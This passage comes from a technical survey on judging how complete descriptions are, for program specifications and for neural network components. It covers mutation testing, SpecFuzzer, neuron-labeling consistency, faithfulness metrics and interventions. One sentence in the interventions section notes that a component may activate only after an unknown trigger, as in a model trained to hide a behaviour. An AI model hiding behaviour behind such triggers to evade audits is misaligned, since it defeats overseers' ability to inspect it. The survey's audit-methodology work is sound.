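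They tested this on two methods that label neurons in image models. Network Dissection compares a neuron's activity with images in which people have marked each concept, and CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on images and text to match neurons to words. On the ResNet-50 network, the most common label for a neuron won an average of 79.2% of the runs with Network Dissection and 66.9% with CLIP-Dissect. On ConvNeXt-Base, Network Dissection was the less consistent of the two. Its most common label won only 27.8% of runs, and it took about seven labels to cover 90% of them. Repeating the labeling adds little computation because the networks process each image only once. In one test, 100 repetitions added about 30% to the running time.

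Yan and colleagues also give a guarantee that the set contains the best concept, assuming it is among the candidates and beats every other by a fixed margin. With enough data, each run picks it with high probability. A concept left out of the set can have won at most five runs, and the best concept is very unlikely to win so few.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks because the argument treats the 100 datasets as independent samples from the original source, when all of them are resampled from one dataset. If that dataset has no sentences about rivers, none of the 100 will have any either. Resampled Quora questions would presumably keep giving BERT's neuron 221 a label about the meaning of songs, even though Wikipedia sentences suggest something else. The 100 datasets are still a good way to see how much a label depends on which examples happen to be drawn from the one dataset.

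*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) avoids overlap between samples by splitting the images that show a behaviour into two disjoint halves. It finds the five most frequent explanations in each half and measures how many appear in both. The two halves still come from the same collection of images.

### Semantic regexes

Another way to limit overfitting is to restrict the description language, as a smaller grammar does in synthesis. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed such a language after looking through thousands of features in Neuronpedia. It borrows its form from regular expressions, the compact patterns that programmers use to search text. It has three basic elements:

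- A *symbol* matches an exact string, such as "color".
- A *lexeme* matches the forms of a word, such as "color", "colors" and "coloring".
- A *field* matches a category, so the field "color" includes "red" and "blue".

A description can put elements in sequence, list alternatives, make an element optional, or require a context such as politics. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` means a time followed by "p.m.".

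Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe 100 features per layer from three sets of sparse autoencoders, once in this language and twice in ordinary English with different prompts. They conclude that the restricted language is as accurate as English, but the statistical support is uneven. Against the better English method, they showed that the restricted-language descriptions were at most 5% worse on *clarity* for all three sets of features, and on each of two other measures for only one set. Clarity tests whether text written from the description activates the feature, so it favors narrow descriptions, as SAGE's sentence-writing test does.

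In the most relevant test, the researchers generated five descriptions from different random samples of activating text for each of five features per layer in GPT-2. The restricted language gave identical descriptions 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0.0% for the two English methods. This suggests that its descriptions depended less on the sample, although the comparison exaggerates the difference because it counts English paraphrases as disagreements. Consistent descriptions can also be inaccurate, since a language with only one possible description would be perfectly consistent.

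Descriptions in the new language were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 139 and 55 for the English methods. We can use the formula from Yan and colleagues to estimate roughly how much the shorter length helps. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 100^139 strings of 139 characters. If we treat each string as a candidate concept with a fixed meaning, the error bound for accuracy with 10,000 inputs is 0.18. For strings of 41 characters, it is 0.10. Both bounds are far worse than the 0.02 for a list of 1,000 concepts, but they are still informative, even though the describing model may have chosen any of those strings after seeing the data.

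Shorter descriptions also seemed to help people. In a study with 24 AI experts and 12 features, participants read a description and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that should not. On nine of the 12 features, they separated the two kinds at least as well with the restricted language as with English. One English description of a feature for "expected to" added that the phrase indicates anticipation about future events. Because of this, a participant wrongly predicted that the feature would be inactive on a sentence that only mentioned the phrase.

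But a short description can leave out too much. The field "musician" described a feature that was active on the names of famous musicians, and it wrongly implies that "guitarist" would activate the feature too. For a feature with no simple pattern, the describing model sometimes produced a long list of alternatives, such as "by", "last", "then" and an opening bracket. The language permits lists of any length, so a description can still overfit by listing its examples one by one. A judge must also still decide what belongs in a field.

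Symbols, lexemes and fields run from specific to general, so they could serve as the series of grammars in Padhi and colleagues' remedy. Boggust and colleagues let the describing model select freely among them. A stricter procedure would try the simplest kinds of description first and allow a more complicated one only if the simpler ones failed on fresh text. That text would have to include inputs that activate the feature weakly and similar inputs that do not activate it. Otherwise, a description that is too narrow would pass at the first step.

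## Comparisons with known correct descriptions

A description can pass tests on new text and still omit much of what a component does. Researchers who already have a correct description can use it as a reference to measure these omissions. They calculate recall, the share of the reference's statements that the tool also found. Recall measures completeness only relative to the reference, so it matters who wrote the reference.

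### Programmers' own contracts

Programmers who use the language Eiffel write contracts (preconditions, postconditions and object invariants) as part of the code, so Eiffel classes come with specifications that people wrote without an inference tool. *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts* (Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer, 2009) compares these contracts with Daikon's output for 25 classes, some from widely used libraries and some written by students. The study used CITADEL, which adapts Daikon to Eiffel.

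Meyer wrote in *Contracts written by people, contracts written by machines* that machines and people are good at different things. Daikon produced more than 19,500 clauses, the single statements that make up a contract. About a third were incorrect or irrelevant. The relevant ones outnumbered the programmers' clauses by about five to one, but Daikon found only about 60% of the programmers' clauses.

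The same results give very different scores depending on the reference. Suppose the programmers wrote 100 clauses, all correct, and each matches at most one of Daikon's. Daikon then reports about 750 clauses, of which about 500 are relevant. Of those relevant clauses, 60 repeat the programmers' clauses, so the two sources together supply about 540 relevant clauses.

| Reference | Daikon's recall | Daikon's precision | Programmers' recall |
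|---|---|---|---|
| The programmers' 100 clauses | 60/100 = 60% | 60/750 = 8% | 100% |
| All 540 relevant clauses | 500/540 = 93% | 500/750 = 67% | 100/540 = 19% |

The 8% is unfair to Daikon because it counts as errors all the true clauses that the programmers left out. Polikarpova and colleagues describe programmers' contracts as generally partial and occasionally incorrect. But the 540 clauses are not a complete reference either, since both sources may have missed others. The banking specification that Chircop and colleagues wrote by hand was incomplete in the same way.

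Counting clauses also gives a trivial clause the same weight as an important one. *Case Studies and Tools for Contract Specifications* (Schiller, Donohue and colleagues, 2014) found that about three-fourths of the contracts in the open-source projects it studied were basic checks that data is present. A tool that inferred only such checks could reach about 75% recall against those contracts. *Inferring Better Contracts* (Wei, Furia and colleagues, 2011) used a much more demanding reference, complete contracts that fully specify what a class does. Its tool also inferred 75% of that reference, with some help from simple contracts that programmers had already written.

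### Later references for programs

Recent tools do better. In *SpecAgent*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their system on a benchmark of 50 C programs with reference specifications. They counted a reference statement as found if a verifier could prove it equivalent to a generated one, even if the wording differed. With the language model DeepSeek-V4, the system had a precision of 96.82% and a recall of 88.95%. AutoSpec, one of the first tools to use language models for this, was nearly as precise (93.71%), but its recall was only 20.26%. A tool can keep its precision high by writing only a few weak statements.

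Higher recall does not always make a specification more useful. Preguss, a tool designed to rule out runtime errors, found 28.22% of the reference statements, while the more general SpecSyn found 61.61%. But Preguss found the statements needed for its task, and it succeeded on 337 of 542 proofs about runtime errors in three real programs, compared with 330 for SpecSyn.

Ma and colleagues also test completeness without a reference. Their system uses a verifier to try to prove, from the specification alone and not the code, that two calls to a function with the same arguments return equal results. For a function that returns the larger of two numbers, a specification might say only that the result is at least as large as each argument. That allows both 5 and 9 for the call (5, 2), so the proof fails. Adding "the result is one of the two arguments" leaves 5 as the only possibility, and the proof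 succeeds. The test covers only the returned value, so a specification can pass without mentioning what else the function changes.

For rules about the order of calls, the reference is an automaton. Researchers usually generate call sequences from both the inferred automaton and the reference. Precision is the share of the inferred automaton's sequences that the reference accepts, and recall is the share of the reference's sequences that the inferred automaton accepts. *Deep Specification Mining* (Le, 2018) describes a tool that reached an average precision of 82.76% and recall of 72.3% on 11 library classes. Its average F1 score was 71.97%, lower than the roughly 77% those two averages would give, so the balance between precision and recall must have varied from class to class.

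*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) infers automata from records of AI agents' actions and scores them without a known correct automaton for comparison. It checks that an automaton accepts real records and rejects invalid ones, and it calls the share of invalid records rejected "precision". The invalid records are random sequences of actions and shuffled versions of real records. An automaton could reject nearly all of these and still accept a record with a single wrong step, a mistake users are more likely to care about.

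### Functions built to be described

Nobody has a correct specification of an ordinary neuron, but researchers can build artificial components whose correct descriptions they know. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham et al., 2023) includes more than 2,000 such functions. Some do arithmetic, sometimes with random output in one interval. Some manipulate strings, for instance by reversing a word and then replacing a letter. Others imitate components that respond to a concept or recall a fact, such as a function that returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia. The model describing a function can run it on inputs of its choice but cannot see the code.

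The known descriptions of the concept functions are only approximate. Schwettmann and colleagues had a language model, Vicuna-13B, judge whether each word belonged to the concept, and used its probability of answering "yes" as the activation. For "road transport", *car* scored 0.98, *bicycle* 0.41 and *train* 0.13. GPT-4 described this function as selective for ground transportation vehicles, which would include trains.

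A judge model scores each description by using it to pick the matching example out of three, so guessing succeeds about a third of the time. With GPT-4's descriptions of string functions, the judge picked correctly 82% of the time. But when GPT-4 had to write a program that reproduced a function's output exactly, it succeeded only 23% of the time. A rough description is often enough for the judge to pick the right example.

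GPT-4 also needed good starting examples. On concept functions, it scored 0.56 when it had to find activating words by itself. It tended to try common words such as *apple*, *dog* and *car*, which reveal little about a function for arachnids. It scored 0.89 when given ten starting words, two of them related to the concept, whether or not it could run further experiments. On factual functions, it scored 0.74 with examples alone, 0.78 with experiments alone, and 0.92 with both. The best agent without starting examples failed to describe 48% of all functions adequately and often missed exceptions that affected only a small part of a function's inputs.

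### Networks with known internals

Later benchmarks use whole networks whose internal workings are known. A tool called Tracr turns a program into the weights of a transformer, the usual design for language models, so the program is a correct description of the network. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The weights Tracr produces look unlike those from ordinary training, and a method that works on them may fail on a real model. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore trains transformers to carry out the same computation with more realistic weights.

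Such networks are hard to make. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same training to 30 further cases, and only eight passed its checks. It also notes that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer. These benchmarks test whether a method finds the right components, not whether it describes them correctly.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents 20 tasks that involve finding features for given concepts in a real model. The best overall scores were 65.82 for Kimi K3 and 65.41 for Claude Opus 5. Agents came close to an expert baseline at choosing features that separate a concept from contrasting text. They did much worse at choosing features that steer the model's output, where the best agent scored 31.47 and the expert baseline scored 57.75.

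### Published analyses as the reference

For real models, a published analysis by human researchers is often the closest thing to a known answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 describe the components of six circuits that earlier papers had analysed. Most of these components were attention heads, which move information from one token to another. GPT-5 then tried to match each description to the correct one from the original paper. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that wrote its descriptions from a fixed set of experimental results.

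Some disagreements were due to errors or simplifications in the papers. One head in the model Pythia-160M had the label "previous-token head", which implies that it attends mainly to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this head correctly would lose marks for disagreeing with the label.

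Claude, the agent's underlying model, had also memorised one of the answers. It could list the components of a well-known GPT-2 circuit and their roles without running any experiments. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with *Mary*. To test how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Performance hardly changed until the scrambled share exceeded 70%, then dropped sharply. Memory therefore can't explain all of the agent's success, but it may have helped when the results were only partly scrambled. Tests that use newly generated functions, as FIND does, are less vulnerable to memorisation.

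Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's output. They score a grouping of heads from −1 to 1, and the score is higher when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. On five tasks, the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18. For a circuit that completes acronyms, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the published one. But the agent's average on that task was −0.02, so the 0.30 was not typical. The test checks only which heads belong together, so a correct group could still have a wrong description.

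### Scores without a reference

Most features have no published analysis, so researchers compare a description with the feature's own activity. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on pets. Suppose a probing dataset has 10,000 images, of which five show dogs, five show cats and ten show wild animals. A hit is an image that fits the description and activates the neuron. A miss activates the neuron without fitting the description, and a false alarm fits the description without activating the neuron.

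| Description | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets (correct) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dogs (too narrow) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Animals (too broad) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.9995 |

Precision is hits / (hits + false alarms), and recall is hits / (hits + misses). "Dogs" has the same precision as the correct description, and "animals" has the same recall. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms. Balanced accuracy averages the share of active images that fit the description and the share of inactive images that don't. It gives "animals" an almost perfect score because only ten of the 9,990 inactive images are false alarms.

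Detection, as Boggust and colleagues compute it, is a balanced accuracy and has the same weakness. They classify the common scores as follows:

| Score | What it tests | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the description matches active passages and not random ones | Slight excess often passes | Penalised |
| Fuzzing | Whether the description matches the tokens that activate the feature | Slight excess often passes | Penalised |
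| Purity | Whether high activations occur only for the described concept | Slight excess often passes | Penalised |
| Clarity | Whether text written from the description activates the feature | Penalised | Slight narrowness often passes |

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by corrupting correct labels. They either removed half of the labels that marked a concept as present, which made the concept too narrow, or added an equal number of wrong ones, which made it too broad. A sound measure should fall in both cases. Balanced accuracy fell for 98.65% of neurons when labels were missing, but for only 53.67% when there were extra ones. Precision had the opposite weakness, falling for 45.73% with missing labels and 99.81% with extra ones.

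Only five measures passed both tests: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms). Correlation passed only when inputs were sampled uniformly at random. OpenAI's original score used a mixture of top activations and random excerpts, and with a mixture like that, correlation fell for only 60.26% of neurons after the researchers added wrong labels. This helps explain why Huang and colleagues found so many faults in descriptions that had scored at least 0.8.

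The next test applied the measures to neurons with known concepts, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, where training assigns a class to each neuron. A perfect measure, which would score 1, would rank every correct pairing of neuron and concept above every incorrect one. Correlation scored 0.88, F1 0.81 and recall 0.67. Correlation with the mixed sample scored only 0.66.

The mixed sample is popular because a random sample has to be very large to include enough examples of a rare feature. Reporting clarity and detection together takes less work than using such a large sample, and each score penalises an error that the other tends to miss. A description can still pass both if it omits a rare use of the feature that no sampled passage contains.

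### Parts of the model with no description

All these scores measure what a description omits about its own component, but a model may also contain activity that belongs to no described component. Inferred program specifications can have both kinds of gap. Daikon can miss an invariant of a procedure that the tests ran, and it cannot report any invariants for a procedure that they never called.

With a stand-in network, the second gap includes the error that the stand-in leaves. If x is the model's real activity and x̂ is the stand-in's version of it, then

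x = x̂ + e

where e is the error. No feature represents e, so describing the features better cannot reduce it. One way to measure its size is

unexplained share = average of |e|² / average of |x − mean of x|²

If this share is 0.2, even perfect descriptions of every feature leave a fifth of the variation unexplained. Researchers can also replace x with x̂ while the model runs and measure how much worse its predictions become. They need both measurements because the size of an error may not reflect how much it affects the output.

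The stand-in leaves out some of the model's computation. A transcoder, for example, does not imitate the attention heads. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) traces how transcoder features influence one another through the model, holding the attention pattern fixed for each input. The resulting account can include information that an attention head moved, but it doesn't explain why the head attended to the token the information came from.

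Golimblevskaia and colleagues' WeightLens method describes features from the network's weights, without a probing dataset or a describing model. It finds tokens with unusually strong connections to a feature and keeps those that activate the feature when given to the model as input. This works for features that respond to particular tokens. Features that depend on context have no stable description of this kind, so the researchers use a second method that picks out the earlier tokens that contributed to each activation.

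Counting the features that have descriptions would overstate coverage. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that models writing feature descriptions often produce vague phrases such as "variety of words on variety of topics". A feature with this label would be counted, even though the label would fit almost any passage.

Neurons are part of the model itself, so describing them directly avoids the error that comes from describing a stand-in. The second gap is then the neurons and activations that nobody describes. The figures from 2026 look fairly small. Cammarata's audits left 2–4% of neuron poles unexplained, and prediction error rose by 2.9% when Tigges and colleagues switched off the weak activations. But the 2.9% is an average, so switching off a component that matters only after a rare trigger phrase would barely change it.

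## Experiments that break a program or component on purpose

Software engineers can estimate how complete a specification is without a correct one to compare it with. In mutation testing, they make copies of the program, put one small fault in each, and count how many of these copies, called mutants, violate the specification. If a mutant behaves differently from the original program but still satisfies the specification, the specification leaves something out.

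### Mutants of a method that returns the smaller number

One example is a method that returns the smaller of two integers, x and y. If x ≤ y, it returns x, and otherwise it returns y. A weak specification requires the result to be at most x and at most y. A strong one also requires the result to be x or y. The correct method satisfies both specifications. The table shows five mutants of the method, tested on the calls (3, 8) and (8, 3).

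| Change to the method | Effect | Weak specification | Strong specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ y becomes x ≥ y | returns 8 for (3, 8) | caught | caught |
| x ≤ y becomes x = y | returns 8 for (3, 8) | caught | caught |
| "return x" becomes "return −x" | returns −3 for (3, 8) | missed | caught |
| "return y" becomes "return y − 1" | returns 2 for (8, 3) | missed | caught |
| x ≤ y becomes x < y | none, for any input | | |

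The last mutant behaves exactly like the original, because when x and y are equal it doesn't matter which one the method returns. No specification should catch it, so it doesn't count:

mutation score = mutants caught / mutants that change the program's behaviour

The weak specification scores 2/4 and the strong one 4/4. The score also depends on the tests. Adding the call (−3, 8) would raise the weak specification's score to 3/4, because the mutant that returns −x gives 3 for this call, which is larger than −3.

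A false specification can still get a high score. The rule "the result is 3" holds for both original calls and catches all four mutants, so it scores as well as the strong specification. Mutation testing measures how much a specification rules out, so a separate check is needed to show that it doesn't rule out correct behaviour.

### OASIs

*OASIs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that looks for both problems in a Java assertion, a condition that should be true whenever execution reaches it. The tool first searches for a false alarm, a correct run that violates the assertion. It replaces the assertion with a branch that runs only when the condition is false, then uses a test generator to look for inputs that reach the branch. For a method that computes x − y and asserts that the result differs from x, it found the call (1057, 0).

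If OASIs finds no false alarm, it searches for a missed fault, which is a mutant and an input that together change some variable visible at the assertion but leave the assertion's result the same. Requiring a changed variable excludes mutants that do nothing. By default, the search takes up to one minute for false alarms and two for missed faults. A programmer then revises the assertion and runs the tool again. OASIs can't determine whether an apparent false alarm is really a bug in the program, so the programmer has to decide.

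The terminology is confusing because "sound" has two meanings. Nimmer and Ernst call an inference method unsound if it can report false rules. Jahangirova and colleagues call an assertion *complete* if it raises no false alarms and *sound* if it misses no faults. "The result is at most x" is true, so a sound inference method could report it, but it is unsound as an assertion because it misses faults.

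In the first evaluation, one of the developers of OASIs revised the assertions. *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average mutation score rose from 50.1% to 98.4%. For invariants that Daikon had inferred, it rose from 60.5% to 98.8% on one Java library and from 50.2% to 95.8% on another. Some of this gain follows from the procedure, because the developer kept revising until OASIs had no more mutants to report. But the work also uncovered four real bugs in a widely used mathematics library. The 2019 paper also reports a study of 29 other people, in which those with OASIs achieved full correctness 33% of the time, compared with 21% for those without it.

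### SpecFuzzer

OASIs helps a person repair an assertion. SpecFuzzer, which Molina, d'Amorim and Aguirre (2022) present in *Fuzzing Class Specifications*, uses mutants to choose among assertions that a program has generated at random. It works in four steps:

1. It reads a Java class and builds a grammar of statements about its fields, including statements about every item in a linked structure, which Daikon's templates don't cover.
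2. It generates 2,000 different candidates at random from this grammar.
3. It runs automatically generated tests and has Daikon discard every candidate that a test contradicts.
4. It runs the same tests on mutants of the class. It discards candidates that no mutant violates, groups the others by which mutants violate them, and keeps the candidate in each group that fails most often.

Step 4 removes statements such as "x ≥ y or x ≤ y", which are true of any program. It also removes most duplicates, since two wordings of the same rule fail on the same mutants. For the method that returns the smaller number, 51 of the 2,000 candidates passed the tests and SpecFuzzer kept nine. Together, these nine are equivalent to the strong specification, although one of them is "if x is less than the result, the result is at most 1", which is true only because x is never less than the result.

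The method that inserts a number into a sorted list was harder. SpecFuzzer kept 16 of the 437 candidates that passed the tests. These included three of the four properties in the reference specification, namely that the list is sorted, that it contains the new number, and that it contains the special value that marks its end. SpecFuzzer missed the fourth, that the list never loops back on itself. Three of the 16 were false. One of these said that the first number in the new list never equals the sum of the third number in the new list and the third number in the old list. Inserting −8 into the list −6, −5, −3 disproves it, because the new list starts −8, −6, −5, and −8 = −5 + (−3). No test had covered a case like this. Step 4 didn't remove the rule because it removes weak and duplicate rules, not false ones, and a mutant can easily violate a rule that holds by coincidence.

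To evaluate the tool, Molina and colleagues wrote 80 reference assertions for 57 methods, then dropped 15 that neither SpecFuzzer nor the two tools they compared it with could express. This left 65 assertions for 43 methods. The paper's introduction puts the share that SpecFuzzer found at 75%, but the detailed results are lower:

| | Assertions reported | Reference assertions found | Share of all 65 | Share of the 41 that SpecFuzzer can express |
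|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4 | 20,277 | 40 | 61.5% | 97.5% |
| After step 4 | 975 | 34 | 52.3% | 82.9% |

If we put back the 15 dropped assertions, the final share is 34/80, or 42.5%. The other two tools found 27.6% and 38.4% of the 65 assertions, but 92.3% and 88.5% of the assertions they produced were correct, compared with 65.8% for SpecFuzzer.

Step 4 cut the output by 95% but lost six correct assertions because no mutant violated them. For example, one method returns −1, 0 or 1 to indicate the direction of a turn. The reference assertion that the result is never outside this range was lost because no mutant returned any other value. Mutation tools make only certain kinds of change, such as swapping an operator, so a correct rule can look useless if breaking it takes another kind of change.

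### The cost of running mutants

Running every test on every mutant is slow. *Enabling Efficient Assertion Inference* (Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) reports that SpecFuzzer takes more than 90 minutes on programs of 180 lines. In the paper's experiments, 12.95% of the mutants were enough to identify all the useful assertions. For one short queue method, the filtering step took 91 minutes and kept 27 assertions, but three mutants would have given the same result.

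It is hard to know in advance which mutants those are, so Garg and colleagues trained a model to predict them from the code around each fault. Inference with only the selected mutants was 46 times faster but missed 12.49% of the assertions. A standard method for removing redundant mutants, designed for evaluating tests, would have missed almost half.

*State Field Coverage* (Molina, Aguirre and Gorla, 2025) measures how much of an object's data an assertion reads, without running the program. Java's linked list has six fields, three of which belong to every node (its stored item and its links to the next and previous nodes). A check can also loop over those three, which makes nine things to cover. A check that the list is empty reads only its size, so it covers 1/9, or 11.1%. A check that counts the items and compares the count with the stored size covers 4/9, or 44.4%.

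This measure took about 1.4 hours per project, compared with about 20 for mutation testing, and it identifies the fields that no assertion reads. But an assertion can read a field without checking it properly. The overall correlation with mutation scores was 0.54 for invariants of data structures and about 0.45 for assertions in tests. Within most projects the correlation was above 0.96, but those figures come from comparing increasingly large selections of the same project's tests, and both measures rise as tests are added. The measure also fails on code that stores nothing. The method that returns the smaller number has no fields, so its weak and strong specifications would both score zero.

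### Breaking the rule instead of the program

In *Testing Mined Specifications* (2012), Gabel and Su change a program so that it violates a rule, then check whether it still works. This reverses the experiment of inserting a fault and checking whether a rule catches it. If the changed program still works, the rule only described how the code happened to behave. This is a stricter standard than Daikon's, since a rule can hold in every run without the program depending on it.

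One tool tests rules about the order of calls, such as "call loadThis before invokeConstructor", by breaking them on purpose. It first runs the unmodified program to check that the program passes its tests, follows the rule, and makes the relevant calls. It then finds the smallest delay that would break the rule. It stores the first call with its arguments, lets the program continue, and makes the stored call after the second one. If the program needs a value from the delayed call before then, the tool substitutes a nearby variable of the right type. Finally, it compares the test results with those of the original program.

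The tool examined 7,848 rules from ten large Java programs:

| Result of delaying the first call | Rules | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The tool could not break the rule | 963 | probably not a specification |
| The program failed before it reached the second call | 1,845 | probably not a specification |
| The program continued and passed its tests | 4,303 | probably not a specification |
| The second call crashed | 154 | probably a specification |
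| The delayed call crashed | 107 | probably a specification |
| The program continued but failed a test later | 476 | probably a specification |

So the tool broke 55% of the rules without any test failing, and classified only 9% (737) as real. The 476 rules in the last row are the most useful to a programmer, because breaking them causes no immediate error. In the search library Lucene, for example, saving changes to an index after closing it silently corrupts the index.

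The negative verdicts are less secure. The tool rejected 2,808 rules, more than a third, without completing an experiment. Gabel and Su argue that a rule their tool can't break is probably unimportant, but they are less sure about rules for which the program failed early. They also checked a random 25 of the 4,303 by hand and found no mistakes, but a sample of that size would contain no mistakes about one time in twenty even if 11% of the verdicts were wrong.

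The positive verdicts can be wrong too. A delayed call can cause a failure unrelated to the rule. Also, a project might always check a list's size before reading from it, so every violation in that project fails, even though other programs can safely skip the check. The whole study took two weeks of computing time.

### Interventions on network components

Interpretability researchers run similar experiments on neural networks. They switch a component off, raise its activation, or replace its activation with one from another input, and observe how the model's output changes. A correct description of the component should help predict the change.

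A description can be tested this way only if it covers the component's effects. For example, the Llama neuron that adds the name *John* fires for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. Describing those two inputs doesn't clearly predict what raising the neuron's activation will do. The description "adds the name *John*" predicts that *John* will become more likely, even in a passage about gardening. It also predicts that switching the neuron off will make *John* less likely where the neuron was active and change nothing where its activation was already zero. A researcher can compare these effects with those of an equally large change to an unrelated neuron.

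Paulo and colleagues proposed a score based on this idea. A language model continues some text with and without the intervention, and a second model judges whether the description fits the altered continuation better than the normal one. They found that features rated uninterpretable by input-based scores could do well on this one. Descriptions of inputs can also be tested through the effects of an intervention. For example, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's real activations with ones predicted from its description.

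An intervention that changes nothing is hard to interpret. The component may have been inactive on all the chosen inputs, just as a fault has no effect if no test runs the faulty line. Gabel and Su guard against this with a preliminary run, and an analyst can do so by recording activations first. Recording won't help if the component becomes active only after an unknown trigger, as may happen in a model trained to hide a behaviour. An intervention may also change nothing because other components do the same job. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so switching off one of those neurons might change little even if its description is correct.

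### Corrupting descriptions to test the scores

Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and corrupt the description. Oikarinen and colleagues did this and found that only five of 18 scores reliably penalise both missing and extra concept labels. The experiment resembles mutation testing, with the corrupted labels as mutants and the score as the program being tested. If a score stays the same after researchers double the number of inputs labelled "dog", they can't use it to judge whether "dog" is the right description.

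The researchers put all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted any fall of more than 0.001 as detecting the change. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, one on real neurons and one on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The 0.001 threshold is low, but many common scores still failed. Recall never fell when the researchers added labels, because extra labels can't make an activating input stop fitting the description.

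Most of the other failures happened because the concepts were rare. In the earlier example of the pet neuron, ten false alarms among 9,990 inactive images lowered balanced accuracy by only 0.0005, too small a drop to count. For simulated neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall passed the test with extra labels. Sparse autoencoder features are usually active on far fewer inputs.

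Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they used real broader categories instead of random extra labels. This matters because random label changes may seem unlike the mistakes that a describing model makes. They present the tests as a minimum requirement, so a score can pass both and still be poor. The tests cover only descriptions of what activates a component. Testing descriptions of its effects requires interventions, and the result can depend on how the researcher intervenes.

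### How the intervention changes a circuit's score

To test a circuit, researchers usually let it run normally, replace the activations of everything else in the model, and see how much of the circuit's behaviour remains. For the GPT-2 circuit that completes a sentence with *Mary* and not *John*, they compare the model's raw scores for the two names:

faithfulness = (score for *Mary* − score for *John*, with only the circuit intact) / (the same difference in the full model)

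The circuit's discoverers reported 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes to the procedure, and some of the results were above 100% or below zero. These choices mattered:

- **The replacement value.** The original study used each component's average activation over similar sentences with three different names. Taking activations from one such sentence instead gave lower scores.
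- **What is replaced.** Replacing a component's whole output affects everything that reads it. Replacing only particular connections between components gave much higher scores. The version that best matches the proposed circuit had a median well above 100%.
- **Where it is replaced.** Replacing activations at every token gave lower scores than sparing the tokens at which the circuit is supposed to act.
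- **How the results are averaged.** Suppose the full model's differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 4/4.1, or about 98%. Calculating the two percentages first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 538%.

Even with one fixed procedure, scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues also compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

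These problems continued in later work. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits of sparse features for sentences whose structure is ambiguous at first. One circuit in the small model Pythia-70M had a faithfulness of 3.48, so its preference for one continuation was about three and a half times the full model's. Two circuits in a Gemma model scored 0.07 and 0.23. Adding features moved the scores towards 1, but slowly and unevenly.

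Knowing a network's internals also doesn't settle which procedure is right. Miller and colleagues studied a small transformer that Tracr had compiled from a program that computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in it supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. If we set this connection to zero, the model loses the positions and fails, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. If we replace its activation with one from another input, nothing changes, so it seems not to belong. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to make mistakes when judged against the circuit that includes this connection, but all three could perfectly recover the circuit that excludes it. Miller and colleagues conclude that nobody can say which circuit is best without first specifying the intervention.

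### States that the network never reaches

A code mutant makes a readable change to a known line, and the rest of the program still follows the rules of the programming language, even if the values it handles are wrong. A network has no such rules for unfamiliar values. Training exposed its later layers only to activations that earlier layers produced, so an activation that never occurs naturally can have effects that reveal little about the component's normal role.

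Suppose a neuron's activation is about 5 on most text and 6 on text about boats. Setting it to zero removes the information about boats, but it also removes the 5 that later layers may rely on for all text. If the model then writes nonsense, that doesn't show the neuron was essential for writing about boats. Replacing the activation with its average is safer for this neuron. But if a neuron's activation is always either 0 or 10, the average may be 5, a value it never takes.

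An activation copied from another real input is a value the model does produce, but it may never occur alongside the activations it is combined with. For example, when researchers keep a circuit's activations from one sentence and take all the others from a second sentence, later layers may receive a mixture that no sentence would produce.

Mutants also reach states that the correct program never does, such as a result of −3 for the call (3, 8). This is useful because a specification is supposed to exclude those states. A component description, however, usually covers only what the component does when the model runs normally, so a wrong prediction after an unnatural intervention may be caused by the intervention rather than by an error in the description. A correct prediction can also mislead, because raising a feature to many times its usual maximum may fill the output with words about boats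 even if the feature has little influence at its normal levels.

Gabel and Su had a milder version of this problem, so they made the smallest change that would break each rule. An auditor can likewise keep a component's values within the range they take on real text, check whether the predicted effect grows with the size of the change, and repeat the test with more than one kind of replacement. If the effect appears only when the component is set to zero, the zero value itself may be causing it.

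## Proofs about neural network components

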